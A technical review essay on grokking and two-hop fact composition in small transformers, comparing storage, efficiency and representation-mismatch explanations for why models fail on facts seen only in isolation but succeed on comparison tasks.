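A model can learn to say when Barack's wife was born without being trained on the separate fact that Michelle is his wife. Ye and colleagues removed every atomic fact from the training data, leaving only two-hop questions, and the model still learned to answer new II questions. It learned much sooner when they put the ID facts back.

If the training data has no atomic facts, it never gives Michelle as the answer to "Barack, *wife*". It shows only that "Barack, *wife*, *born in*" leads to 1964 and "Barack, *wife*, *comes from*" leads to Chicago, and that questions beginning "Malia, *mother*" lead to the same answers. With enough such overlaps, it is presumably more efficient for the model to use one shared vector for both beginnings. That vector would act as an unnamed bridge entity.

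Ye and colleagues argue that atomic facts speed this up because they train the same vector that two-hop questions use. Training on these facts restricts the vector to a region from which the network can produce the name "Michelle", leaving fewer possibilities to search. To check this, the researchers removed some ID facts from the atomic training data but kept two-hop questions that relied on them. Training on those questions taught the model the missing facts, which it could state when asked. This ability appeared at about the same time as its ability to answer new II questions.

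In a harsher version of the experiment, by contrast, all ID facts were removed and only the OOD facts were left in atomic form. The model at first recovered some of the missing ID facts, then lost them again while its accuracy on II questions kept rising. So the bridge does not have to be readable for composition to work. The logit lens revealed the bridge in the standard experiment because the atomic facts had made it readable, and a researcher who relied on the lens alone could miss a working circuit in a model trained differently.

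### Why does the generalising circuit win?

Wang and colleagues argue that a network that already answers its training questions correctly still builds a second, generalising circuit because that circuit has less to store than the first.

A memorising circuit stores every atomic fact and every inferred fact in the training data. With 40,000 atomic facts, of which 38,000 are ID, that comes to

N_mem = 40,000 + 38,000φ.

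A generalising circuit stores all the atomic facts in its lower layers. In its upper layers, it needs another copy of those that training uses as a second hop, which can be at most the 38,000 ID facts:

N_gen ≤ 40,000 + 38,000 = 78,000.

At φ = 7.2, the memorising circuit has to store 313,600 facts and the generalising circuit at most 78,000, about a quarter as many. If N_gen is at its upper limit, the two circuits store the same number of facts at φ = 1.

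That break-even point is too pessimistic about the generalising circuit. At low ratios, many ID facts never occur as a second hop, and the upper layers have no need to store them. When training chains are a random sample, the expected share of ID facts that never occur as a second hop is about e^(−φ), so a better estimate is

N_gen ≈ 40,000 + 38,000(1 − e^(−φ)).

| φ | Memorising | Generalising | Ratio |
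|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59,000 | 55,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 78,000 | 64,000 | 1.2 |
| 3.6 | 176,800 | 77,000 | 2.3 |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | 78,000 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 724,000 | 78,000 | 9.3 |

By this estimate, the generalising circuit never has to store more than the memorising one, because a set of chains cannot contain more distinct second hops than chains. Its advantage is small below φ = 1, but the estimate gives no threshold below which we should expect the model to memorise instead.

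The 8-layer model has room to memorise all 313,600 facts that memorising requires, and it does memorise them. Its layers contain about 57 million weights, or roughly 180 per fact. Something other than lack of room must therefore favour the switch to a solution that stores less.

### From fewer facts to smaller weights

Weight decay can supply that preference. Varma and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

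total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and α sets the strength of the decay. Even when every training answer is correct, the network can still lower its prediction loss by raising the logit of the right answer, which makes it more confident. That usually takes larger weights, and the second term penalises them. Training settles where the two pressures balance.

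Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Strengthening the more efficient circuit raises the model's confidence more for the same increase in the weight penalty, so training can lower the total loss by strengthening that circuit and letting the other shrink. Accuracy on the training data stays perfect throughout, and accuracy on new questions rises if the efficient circuit is also the one that generalises.

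Generalisation is delayed only if the generalising circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a small simulation with two ready-made lookup tables. On new questions, one table gave correct answers and the other gave confident wrong ones. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorised early and generalised late, as usual. When the generalising table was less efficient, the network never generalised. When both tables learned at the same speed, the network generalised without delay.

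They also measured efficiency in real networks trained on modular addition. They trained some networks on random answers, so that those networks could only memorise. As the number of examples grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit, while networks that had generalised needed weights of the same size.

Wang and colleagues apply this argument to stored facts by using the number of facts as a proxy for the size of the weights. They reason that when there are many facts, the rest of each circuit is small by comparison. The argument then fits the learning curves, since a higher φ widens the gap between the circuits, adding entities at the same φ does not change it, and stronger weight decay increases the pressure to switch. Pan and colleagues cite further work in which stronger weight decay and smaller initial weights favoured rule-following solutions over memorising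 ones.

The count also fits the later experiment without atomic facts. At φ = 7.2, memorising the two-hop questions alone means storing 273,600 facts, while generalising takes about 76,000, one set for each hop, so the model should still end up using the generalising circuit, and it does.

### Does the count predict when the switch comes?

Adding the ID facts back to that experiment raises the ratio between the two circuits only from 3.6 to 4.1, yet the model generalises much sooner. The timing evidently depends on how easily training can find the generalising circuit, as well as on how much that circuit saves.

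The count also doesn't match the thresholds that later work proposes. *Grokking in the Wild* puts the ratio needed for slow generalisation at around 3.6 and for faster generalisation at up to 18, far above a break-even point at 1. But 3.6 and 18 are also the lowest and highest ratios in the original composition experiments, so they may reflect what researchers tried more than where generalisation begins. A higher threshold in practice would not refute the efficiency argument, because at φ = 1 the generalising circuit saves less than a fifth of the storage, and the pressure to switch could be too weak to have an effect within any practical training run.

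A formula for the delay itself makes a harder test. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive that the number of steps between memorising and generalising grows in proportion to

(1/γ) · ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²),

where the fraction compares the squared size of the weights after memorising with their squared size after generalising. The rate γ is at least the learning rate times the weight decay. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a related task, the delay followed this pattern fairly closely.

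Suppose that the squared size of the weights is proportional to the number of stored facts, and take the constant of proportionality in the formula as 1. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the delay would be at most ln(4.0)/0.00001, or about 139,000 steps, at φ = 7.2 and about 223,000 steps at φ = 18. In the experiments, the composition model took roughly 700,000 steps at φ = 7.2 and had almost no delay at φ = 18. A different constant could correct the figure for φ = 7.2, but the formula would still predict a longer delay when the gap between the circuits is bigger, because the weights have further to shrink, whereas the delay in the composition experiments gets shorter as the gap grows.

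Either the number of facts is a poor measure of the size of the weights, or shrinking the weights is not what takes the time. Wang and colleagues did not measure the size of each circuit's weights, so we cannot tell from their results which explanation is right. The formula also assumes that the network first settles into a fully memorised solution, which the model never did at φ = 18.

The overall size of the weights may not be the right quantity for this model. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the size fixed by rescaling the weights after every step of training on modular addition. The networks generalised at every size in the main range they tried, but took exponentially longer with larger weights, which is good evidence that weight size can control the timing. However, the effect changed in networks with layer normalisation, a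 rescaling step that GPT-2's design also includes, because the overall size of the weights no longer fixes the scale of the network's output. The same paper reviews cases of grokking without any weight decay, including some where the weights grew as the network generalised. Varma and colleagues accept that such cases make their own explanation incomplete. They suspect that training weakly favours efficient circuits even without weight decay, and that weight decay strengthens this preference.

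They also leave open why generalising circuits develop slowly. Their simulation built in the slowness by making the strength of the generalising table the product of two numbers that both started small, so each grew slowly while the other was small. A similar dependence may arise naturally in two-hop composition. Learning (Michelle, *born in*) → 1964 in the upper layers helps with many questions only once the different routes to Michelle lead to similar vectors, and training does little to make those vectors similar until the upper layers use them. Two effects that a count of stored facts doesn't capture would shorten this delay. Atomic facts would give the vectors a common form in advance, as they did in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, and a higher φ would make each second-hop fact occur in more training questions.

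## Why does composition fail on facts seen only on their own?

In the trained model, the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure on facts seen only on their own to this split, because each layer can use only the facts stored in its own weights.

### The storage explanation

With its assumptions written out, their argument has five steps.

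1. The second lookup needs the bridge entity, which the network has only once the lower layers have finished. The second lookup therefore happens in the upper layers.
2. The facts are random, so nothing else in the data implies that Michelle was born in 1964. The upper layers can retrieve 1964 only if their own weights hold that fact.
3. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if some training question uses it as a second hop.
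4. No training question uses an OOD fact as a second hop. The fact occurs only on its own, and the lower layers can answer it without help, so the upper layers have no copy.
5. By the time the network has found the bridge entity, the computation has left the lower layers, and an ordinary transformer never returns to them.

Step 3 is a claim about what training rewards. Wang and colleagues write that the model "does not have any incentive" to store other facts in its upper layers. If those layers acquired a copy of (Michelle, *born in*, 1964) that no training question used, the copy could not lower the prediction loss, and weight decay would shrink the weights that held it. Training therefore never produces such copies. Storage space is not the main obstacle, since copies of all 2,000 OOD facts would add less than 3 per cent to the roughly 78,000 facts that the generalising circuit already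 stores.

Step 4 is less certain. A question about a single fact passes through all eight layers, and the loss depends only on the last layer's output, so the network could retrieve the answer in the upper layers instead. Experiments are needed to find out where the network stores the OOD facts.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose looked for the two copies in a different way in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. Earlier work had found that a well-trained transformer can store about 2 bits of information per weight. They trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million weights, on two-hop questions about invented people. Then they calculated how much information the models would hold under different assumptions. If a model stores each fact once and uses it for both hops, a complete set of facts takes

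N log₂ N₀ + N Σ log₂ |V_a| bits,

where N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names, and |V_a| is the number of possible values for attribute a. If the model needs a separate copy for each hop, the second term doubles:

N log₂ N₀ + 2N Σ log₂ |V_a| bits.

Counting each fact twice fitted the limit of 2 bits per weight far better than counting it once. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, the results suggested that they stored each fact only once. This supports the storage explanation without examining hidden states, but it assumes that the 2-bit limit holds, and the researchers' own models reached only about 1.6 bits per weight on single facts. The researchers also trained classifiers to recover the bridge entity from the hidden states, without success, and they do not consider the capacity results conclusive.

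### Following one OOD question through the layers

Suppose both facts behind "Barack's wife was born in" are OOD. Training included (Barack, *wife*, Michelle) as a single fact, so the lower layers can retrieve Michelle at the position of *wife*. Wang and colleagues found that on OOD questions, as on ID questions, S[5, *wife*] encodes the bridge entity and S[5, *born in*] encodes the second relation.

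From layer 6 on, attention can bring Michelle to the position of *born in*. The upper layers have been trained on both inputs separately. About 19 of Michelle's 20 facts are ID facts, and at φ = 7.2 each of those is the second hop of about seven training questions. If (Michelle, *comes from*, Chicago) is one of these ID facts, the upper layers can turn the same vector into "Chicago" when the question ends in *comes from*. On average, each relation is also the second relation in nearly 1,400 training questions. But the upper layers haven't learned the combination of Michelle and *born in*, so they produce some other answer.

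The lower layers do store the fact needed to answer the question. They would retrieve 1964 if the word "Michelle" were in the prompt. But when they processed *born in*, the information that the person is Michelle had not yet reached that position, and they do not run again there.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, also found that an ordinary eight-layer model could recover the bridge entity on OOD questions but never the answer. In their model, though, the bridge became readable later on OOD questions, from about layer 7 rather than at layer 5 as on ID questions. They conclude that the model retrieves an OOD bridge too late to use it. In such a model, the upper layers lack the second fact needed for an OOD question, and even if they stored it, almost no layers would be left to use it.

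The results may disagree because the models had reached different stages of training. Ye and colleagues could read almost every OOD bridge at layer 5, but only late in training. Kohli and colleagues used a tenth as much weight decay, which probably slowed the later stages.

### Which questions should fail?

The storage explanation predicts which of the four kinds of two-hop question a model can answer. If the lower layers hold every atomic fact, the model can use any fact as the first hop. It can use a fact as the second hop only if that fact appeared as a second hop in training.

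| Question | First fact in lower layers | Second fact in upper layers | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Yes | Yes | Success | Near-perfect after grokking |
| OI | Yes | Yes | Success | Success, but much later |
| IO | Yes | No | Failure | Near zero |
| OO | Yes | No | Failure | Near zero |

The last column shows the pattern that Ye and colleagues observed over their three stages of training. Zili Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where OI accuracy passed 80 per cent in a run of 3.5 million steps. OI and IO questions each contain one ID fact and one OOD fact, so the difference in results must come from the position of the OOD fact. The success on OI questions is also good evidence for part of step 4, because the model could not answer them unless its lower layers held most of the OOD facts.

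However, training never uses an OOD fact as either a first hop or a second hop. To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues took some ID facts and removed only the training questions that used them as second hops. For example, (Michelle, *mother*, Marian) could still appear on its own and at the start of "Michelle's mother was born in", but not at the end of "Barack's wife's mother is". The model consistently failed on new questions that needed a withheld fact as the second hop, while its performance on all other questions was unaffected.

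This experiment gave the same result whether the training data contained only two-hop questions or also included every atomic fact. A model can recall a fact on its own and use it as the first hop in many questions, and still be unable to use it as the second hop. This is what one would expect if the upper layers need their own copy of the fact.

The model was also more accurate on facts that training had used more often as second hops. Ye and colleagues found this by grouping facts by their number of uses, at a checkpoint where the model was only partway to generalising.

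In the standard dataset, where φ = 7.2, almost every ID fact is used as a second hop at least once. Random sampling of chains leaves out a fraction of about e^(−7.2), or roughly 28 of the 38,000 ID facts. At φ = 0.5, roughly the ratio behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, it would leave out about 61 per cent. If the storage explanation is right, even a fully developed generalising circuit could then answer only about 39 per cent of new II questions, so a low ratio would limit how much the model can ever generalise, as well as how quickly it does so.

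Ye and colleagues also tested three-hop questions. They used 1,000 entities and 10,000 atomic facts, 20 per cent of them OOD, and trained the model on 120,000 three-hop questions built from ID facts. Each of the three facts in a test question can be ID or OOD, so there are eight kinds of question. The model learned to answer only the two kinds in which the second and third facts were both ID, whether the first was ID or OOD, as the storage explanation predicts.

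### Why do OI questions take so long?

The storage explanation predicts that the model will eventually answer OI questions, but does not account for the delay. By the time II accuracy is high, the upper layers already hold the second fact, and the lower layers can usually retrieve the bridge entity from the first fact.

Sometimes the model never learns to answer OI questions. Ye and colleagues varied the share of ID facts while keeping φ and the total number of atomic facts fixed. The model learned to answer OI questions when 80 per cent of the facts were ID, but at 50 or 30 per cent it learned to answer II questions and not OI ones. In another run, they removed the ID facts as single statements but kept the OOD ones, and OI accuracy stayed near chance.

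In these runs, nothing prevented the model from storing both facts in the right layers, so storage alone is probably not enough. The bridge entity must also reach the upper layers in a form they can use. Those layers were trained on the vectors that ID first hops produce, and an OOD first hop may produce a different vector even when the logit lens decodes both as "Michelle".

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) calls two pieces of input functionally equivalent if they lead to the same answers in the same contexts, as "Barack, *wife*" and "Malia, *mother*" do. Models can generalise by substituting one equivalent piece for another, and they seem to do this by giving equivalent pieces similar internal vectors.

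When "Barack, *wife*" is an OOD fact, no two-hop training question shows that Barack's wife and Malia's mother are the same person, so the model has to learn this from the single facts. Training on the ID fact (Malia, *mother*, Michelle) connects the name "Michelle" to the vector at *mother*, which two-hop questions about Malia's mother also use. Training on the OOD fact (Barack, *wife*, Michelle) connects the same name to the vector at *wife*. Over time, the two vectors move closer together. Without the ID statement, the name no longer links them, which fits the failure in the run that left such statements out.

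The single fact "Barack, *wife*" and the two-hop question "Barack, *wife*, *born in*" start the same way, so the vector at *wife* is the same in both. But *born in* follows "Michelle" in its single fact and "Barack, *wife*" in the two-hop question, so the network processes it in a different context. Ye and colleagues use this difference to explain why only the first hop extends to OOD facts.

They also call the success on OI questions illusory, arguing that the model "cheats" by reusing vectors that ID facts have shaped. This seems too harsh. To use an OOD fact as a first hop, the model has to represent the fact's answer in a form the second hop can use, and moving the vectors together does this.

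### What do single facts teach the upper layers?

Zili Zhang and colleagues offer a somewhat different explanation, based on what the upper layers do when the model answers a question about a single fact. They first checked whether the first hop was causing the failures.

They took an ID training question, such as "Barack's wife was born in", and replaced the vector at *wife* after layer 5. The replacement came from a single fact about the same bridge entity, such as the vector at *mother* in "Malia's mother". If the upper layers treat the two vectors as interchangeable, the answer should still be 1964. (In the similar test by Ye and colleagues, the new vector stood for a different person, so the answer had to change.)

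Two controls ruled out simpler explanations. The first replaced the vector with random noise, which lowered accuracy and so shows that the answer depended on the vector. The second replaced the vector at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so the model could not rely on a trace of 1964 already there.

Early in training, the swap usually failed. Swaps that used ID facts began to succeed as II accuracy rose, and those that used OOD facts followed later, as OI accuracy rose. By the end of training, the upper layers could use a bridge vector from an OOD fact. IO and OO questions still failed, so the fault had to be in the second lookup.

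The next experiment asked how much work the upper layers do. For single facts, Zili Zhang and colleagues looked for one matrix W that would turn the vector after layer 5 into the vector after layer 8 at the same position:

S[8, *born in*] ≈ W · S[5, *born in*]

When W was fitted on some facts and tested on others, the match was almost perfect. Since the facts are random, a matrix fitted on other people's facts could not supply Michelle's birth year, so "1964" must already be in the vector after layer 5. The upper layers only have to convert it into the output format.

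For two-hop questions, the match from layer 5 was much worse, and it improved gradually with later starting layers. The simpler explanation is that after layer 5, the vector at *born in* contains the relation but not yet Michelle, who is still represented at the position of *wife*. No calculation on that vector alone, linear or not, could produce 1964. Zili Zhang and colleagues take the poor match to mean that the second hop needs a non-linear operation, but the experiment shows when the answer becomes available and little about how complicated the second lookup is.

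A third experiment tested the same idea by blocking attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, it stopped the position of *born in* from reading the position of Michelle. Accuracy fell significantly with the block in the lower layers but only slightly with it in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, the experiment stopped *born in* from reading *wife*. Blocking the lower layers then made almost no difference, while blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

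This is stronger evidence than the matrix fit because it changes the computation and measures the result. The model looks up single facts in its lower layers and the second fact of a two-hop question in its upper layers. Zili Zhang and colleagues conclude that training does not prepare the upper layers for this lookup, because single facts train them only to pass on a finished answer.

### Training only the upper layers

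If this diagnosis is right, repairing the model should not require changing its lower layers. Zili Zhang and colleagues started with the model that had trained for 3.5 million steps and could already answer II and OI questions, then repeated the following procedure for several rounds.

1. They trained the model on its ordinary data for a while, so that it would not lose its existing abilities.
2. They collected layer-5 vectors from II training questions, covering every entity as a bridge and every relation as a second relation.
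3. For each OOD fact, such as (Michelle, *born in*, 1964), they put the vectors for Michelle and *born in* directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output 1964.

Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially. This phase took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training. The speed makes sense if the upper layers already had a working lookup and needed only 2,000 more facts.

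The extra training included no two-hop questions about OOD facts, but it gave the upper layers the same task as the second half of one. They received the bridge and the relation in the usual form and learned the correct answer. The result is good evidence that the fault is in the upper layers. It does not show whether those layers had lacked the facts or a way of using them, because the training provided both.

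A variation is more informative on this point. After each pass through the training data, Zili Zhang and colleagues also trained the upper four layers on every atomic fact, ID and OOD. This time they used embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them. In a second version, they removed atomic facts from the ordinary training data and taught them separately to the lower four layers and the upper four. The approximate accuracies, in per cent, were these:

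| Training on atomic facts | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Over 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary training, plus embeddings into the upper layers | 6 | Nearly 100 | 4 |
| Lower and upper layers taught separately | 25 | High | 15 |

With embeddings added to ordinary training, the model could answer almost every IO question, so its upper layers now held the OOD facts and could use them. Yet it answered only 4 per cent of OO questions, which use the same OOD facts for the second hop and differ only in that their bridge entity comes from an OOD first hop. OI accuracy fell to 6 per cent, which shows that bridge entities from OOD first hops had stopped working. If the two hops succeed or fail independently, OO accuracy should be about 6 per cent, close to the observed 4 per cent.

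Zili Zhang and colleagues suspect that teaching the same facts in two different forms had interfered with the alignment of the bridge vectors. Accuracy on OO questions improved when they taught the two halves separately, which supports this, but it still reached only 15 per cent. Answering an OO question correctly evidently requires both a copy of the second fact in the upper layers and a bridge vector that those layers can use.

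### Is the fact missing, or does the model lack a way to use it?

In both the storage explanation and the mismatch explanation, the lower layers find the bridge entity but the upper layers fail to retrieve the answer, and training on a single OOD fact does not prevent this failure. The two explanations also predict the same results for II, OI, IO and OO questions.

Wang and colleagues think the upper layers lack the fact, while Zili Zhang and colleagues write that these layers learn to map answers to outputs rather than to reason. Taken literally, the second explanation means that the upper layers lack a general skill, but they use that skill successfully on II and OI questions. And because the data is random, no amount of skill could produce Michelle's birth year without a stored copy of it. The experiment by Ye and colleagues also supports the first explanation, because practice with thousands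 of other second hops did not help with the withheld ones.

The mismatch explanation is probably better read as filling in step 4 of the storage argument. The upper layers acquire no copy of an OOD fact because, whenever that fact comes up in training, the lower layers have already looked it up. On this reading, the two explanations describe the same failure.

It is still unclear whether having the fact in the upper layers is enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Tianyi Zhang and Chen treat two requirements as separate conditions. Both hops must run the computation that answers single facts, and the bridge must enter the second hop in the form in which an entity normally enters a question. *DiscoLoop* (2026) supports this separation. When the same layers run twice, the second pass can access every stored fact, but the paper reports that some out-of-distribution failures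 remain and links them to the form of the bridge vector.

An experiment on a language model also suggests that the layers where facts are stored do not fully explain the failure. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained invented first-hop facts into the earlier layers of Llama 3 8B and second-hop facts into later ones, but the model still could not combine them. They point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, so wrong order alone could not explain chance-level accuracy. However, the model learned the second fact from questions that named its subject, so the later layers may have learned to retrieve it only from that kind of input. The staged training also damaged the model's recall of single facts, which makes the failure harder to interpret.

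Two further experiments could test whether the upper layers lack individual facts or a general ability to look up OOD facts. One is to repeat the upper-layer training with only half of the OOD facts and then test IO questions about the other half. Accuracy should rise only for the trained half if individual facts are missing, but for both halves if the general ability is missing. Zili Zhang and colleagues trained on all the OOD facts, so their result fits either explanation. Venuto and Venuto did something similar by changing the format of only some OOD facts in the training data. This partly worked in a small dataset, as expected if each fact needs its own training, but did not work in the full-sized dataset within the training time.

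The other experiment would use a model like the one Kohli and colleagues examined, whose upper layers may already store some OOD facts. Their tests used OO questions, in which the bridge entity became readable only around layer 7. In an IO question, the bridge would be ready by layer 5, in time for a lookup in layers 6 and 7. If the model still failed, researchers could feed its upper layers vectors for Michelle taken from two-hop questions and, separately, from single facts that name her. If only one kind of vector produced 1964, the upper layers would contain the fact, and the failure would come from the form of the bridge vector.

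## Why does comparison succeed on facts seen only on their own?

Wang and colleagues attribute the different results for comparison and composition to the timing of the lookups. A comparison question names both people, so the network can look up both ages at the same time. In composition, the second lookup needs the result of the first, so it happens in later layers, which don't store the facts seen only on their own.

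### The comparison circuit

A comparison question consists of three tokens, an attribute followed by two entities. For *age*, Michelle, Barack, the answer is "younger". Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and causal tracing to the comparison model, as they had to the composition model, and found this circuit:

*age* → younger, contemporary, older, at S[7, *age*]

*age* + Michelle → 62, at S[5, Michelle]

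*age* + Barack → 65, at S[5, Barack]

62 + 65 + the three labels → younger, at S[8, Barack]

By layer 5, the network has retrieved each person's age at the position of that person's name. Layers 6 to 8 compare the two ages and select the matching label.

Every attribute has its own three labels, and the network encodes them at the attribute's position. Since that position comes first, its vector is the same in every question about age. It can contain the three possible answers, but not which one is right. Only layer 8 comes after S[7, *age*], so if swapping that state changes the prediction, layer 8 must use it.

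After grokking, the model looks up the two ages independently. Barack's position comes after Michelle's, so information about Michelle could affect the lookup of Barack's age, but causal tracing showed that changing the first entity left the hidden state S[5, Barack] unaffected.

The order of the tokens probably helps. Because the attribute comes first, the network has the information it needs at each name to look up that person's value. If the attribute came last, the network would have to retrieve all 20 of a person's values in advance or make both lookups at the attribute's position. Wang and colleagues did not test that order.

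### What changes during grokking

The three labels are readable at S[7, *age*] from the start of grokking, but at first the prediction depends on them only weakly. This dependence becomes much stronger as training continues, as does the prediction's dependence on S[5, Michelle]. Over the same period, the two ages gradually become readable at the two names. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model moves from memorised comparisons to the circuit above, much as it does in composition.

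The paper reports no such strengthening for S[5, Barack], probably because the model also produces its answer at Barack's position. A memorised answer has to pass through the same position, so swapping the state there would affect the prediction even before the circuit forms.

In composition, by contrast, the bridge entity was readable from the start, because a two-hop question begins with the same two tokens as a single fact. A comparison question reverses their order. From the single fact (Michelle, *age*, 62), the model learns to produce 62 at the position of *age*, but in the comparison *age* comes first and the model needs 62 at Michelle's position. Learning the single fact does not automatically put it there, so the gradual appearance of the ages is better evidence of a new computation than the presence of the bridge entity was.

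The reversal also makes the OOD result more impressive. OOD facts appear in training only with the entity first, yet the model can use them with the attribute first. This may be because the lower layers combine the entity and the attribute into one vector before the lookup, so their order matters little. Training on ID facts, which appear in both orders, would encourage this.

### Why one copy of each fact is enough

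Suppose that Barack's age is an OOD fact. When the model compares him with Michelle, the lower layers retrieve 65 at his name, and after that it doesn't matter whose age it is. The upper layers have compared 65 with other values many times, because about 900 ID facts also have that value. They don't need their own copy of the fact about Barack.

Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that the model stores each fact only in its lower layers and retrieves OOD facts the same way as ID facts. Their published traces do not show OOD comparisons separately, so they infer this from the general circuit and the high OOD accuracy. The inference is reasonable, because an age that became available only in the last layers would arrive too late for the comparison.

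Storing one copy also gives the generalising circuit a bigger advantage. With 20,000 atomic facts, of which 18,000 are ID, the two circuits have to store about

N_mem = 20,000 + 18,000φ and N_gen = 20,000,

leaving out the small rule for ordering values. At φ = 7.2, that is 149,600 items against 20,000, a ratio of 7.5, compared with 4.0 for composition. This overstates the difference somewhat, since a memorised comparison has only three possible answers and takes less space than a value with 20.

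In effect, a comparison uses both of its facts the way a two-hop question uses its first fact. The composition model also learned to use OOD facts as first hops, though much later than ID facts. The delay may be shorter for the comparison model because about 900 ID facts lead to each value, while only about 19 lead to each bridge entity. Training therefore has more opportunities to make the model represent a value the same way whichever fact it comes from.

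### Parallel lookups or a small rule?

The design of the two tasks suggests another reason for the different results, which the original experiments did not test. After the lookups, the upper layers of the comparison model only have to order pairs of values, and training covers practically every case they need. There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, and at φ = 7.2 the training data contain 129,600 comparisons, or about 324 for each pair. Even if the network learned the order separately for each of the 20 attributes, each of the 8,000 combinations of attribute and value pair would appear about 16 times.

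In composition, the upper layers have to look up a second fact, which can be any of the 40,000 random facts, including the 2,000 that training never uses as a second hop. So comparison might succeed because it looks up both facts in parallel, or because its last step has few enough cases for training to cover.

The results on OI questions help to separate these. The model looks up the facts one after the other, but training has used the second fact as a second hop, and the model eventually answers these questions. Sequential lookups therefore don't prevent success by themselves. The evidence lacks a task with parallel lookups and a last step that training does not fully cover.

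| Task | Lookups | Has training covered the last step? | OOD result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Side by side | Yes | Success |
| Composition, OI | One after the other | Yes | Success, but late |
| Composition, IO and OO | One after the other | No | Near zero |
| Random table, withheld entries | Side by side | No | Not tested |

Researchers could fill the gap by replacing the ordering rule with a table that assigns a random answer to each of the 400 pairs of values. The training data would state all 400 entries as single facts but use only 360 in questions about people. The other 40 would be like OOD facts in composition, which the model can recall but has never used in the upper layers.

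The storage explanation predicts that the model would fail on questions that need one of those 40 entries but succeed with OOD people on the other 360. Success would then depend on whether training covered the last step, and parallel lookup would help only by leaving the upper layers so little to learn. If the model also answered questions that need the 40 entries, parallel lookup would be doing more than the storage explanation allows. The table has to be random because a network that learned an order could extend it to pairs it had never seen.

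### Replications and related tasks

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) ran the closest replication in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-type models for up to 200,000 steps at a ratio of 12.6. They split the 1,000 entities rather than the facts, and no training comparison mentioned an OOD entity. This is a stricter test than the original, where an entity with one OOD fact usually had about 18 ID facts and so appeared in many training comparisons about other attributes.

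The task was also slightly different. The model had to name the entity with the highest or lowest value, so in the OOD test it had to answer with names that had never been the answer to a training comparison. Without written steps, the models reached these accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, three entities | 100 | 91 |
| Comparison, more entities | 100 | 86 |
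| Two-hop composition | 100 | 0 |
| Sorting, three entities | 100 | 18 |
| Sorting, four entities | 100 | 4 |
| Intersection | 100 | 0 |

The contrast between comparison and composition is as sharp as in the original experiments. Sorting is harder to interpret. It starts with the same parallel lookups as comparison, but the model has to output several names in order, and the values range up to 100 instead of 20. The larger range fits the idea that a small last step matters, but it can't be the only problem. The score counts each position separately, so listing the three names in random order would get about a third of them right. The model did worse than that, so it seems to have had trouble producing the list at all.

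In the intersection task, the model gets several attributes and a value and has to name the one entity that has that value for all of them. It could search for each attribute in parallel, but it would have to go from value to entity, and the training data give the facts from entity to value. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models almost never manage such inverse searches unless the training data also give the facts in reverse. Parallel lookups are evidently not enough if the model can't do each one in the required direction.

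*Grokking in the Wild* provides a second replication, with facts based on Wikipedia. The researchers used a language model to expand small sets of facts and questions into 1,000 atomic facts and 8,000 inferred ones for the comparison task. An 8-layer transformer reached 96 per cent on OOD comparisons but only 7 per cent on OOD composition, in the best of three runs. The comparisons only asked whether two places were in the same country, so the model had to check whether two values matched but not put them in order, and guessing would be right about half the time if the answers were balanced. The paper also gives two definitions of OOD, one of which requires only a new combination of facts, and reports much smaller gains when the facts came in full paragraphs. It supports the contrast between the tasks but is weaker evidence about facts that training never combined.

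Two replications and a handful of related tasks are limited evidence for a general claim about parallel lookups, and some results conflict with it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models compared birth months with 86 to 89 per cent accuracy, against 54 per cent for guessing, but barely beat guessing on an attribute with 100 possible values.

This also fits the idea that the size of the last step matters, since 12 months make 144 pairs and 100 values make 10,000. But the largest training set had about 250 examples per pair, so coverage cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained the models on the biographies first, and only then taught them to compare, by training a small addition to the existing weights. The original facts may therefore never have become available at each name in the middle layers. By contrast, Wang and colleagues trained facts and comparisons together, so putting the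 values where the comparison needed them reduced the training error.

Something like the comparison circuit may exist in models trained on ordinary text. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They could predict each person's birth year well with a linear formula from the vector at the end of the name. Shifting the vector at the second name along the direction that encoded the year changed the model's answers more often than shifting it in a random direction, but only in about the first half of the layers.

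One would expect this if the model looks up each year at the person's name and later layers then move it elsewhere. However, the test counted any change in the answer, even in the wrong direction. The model also compared birth and death years with only about 75 per cent accuracy, even though the researchers had removed people whose dates it could not recall. For latitudes, accuracy was 56 per cent, close to guessing, and shifting the vector had little more effect than a random shift.

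### Working out values that training never states

Wang and colleagues also built a harder comparison task, in which the model never sees the OOD values. The training data includes the values of ID facts, comparisons between ID entities, and comparisons between ID and OOD entities. At test time, the model must compare two OOD entities.

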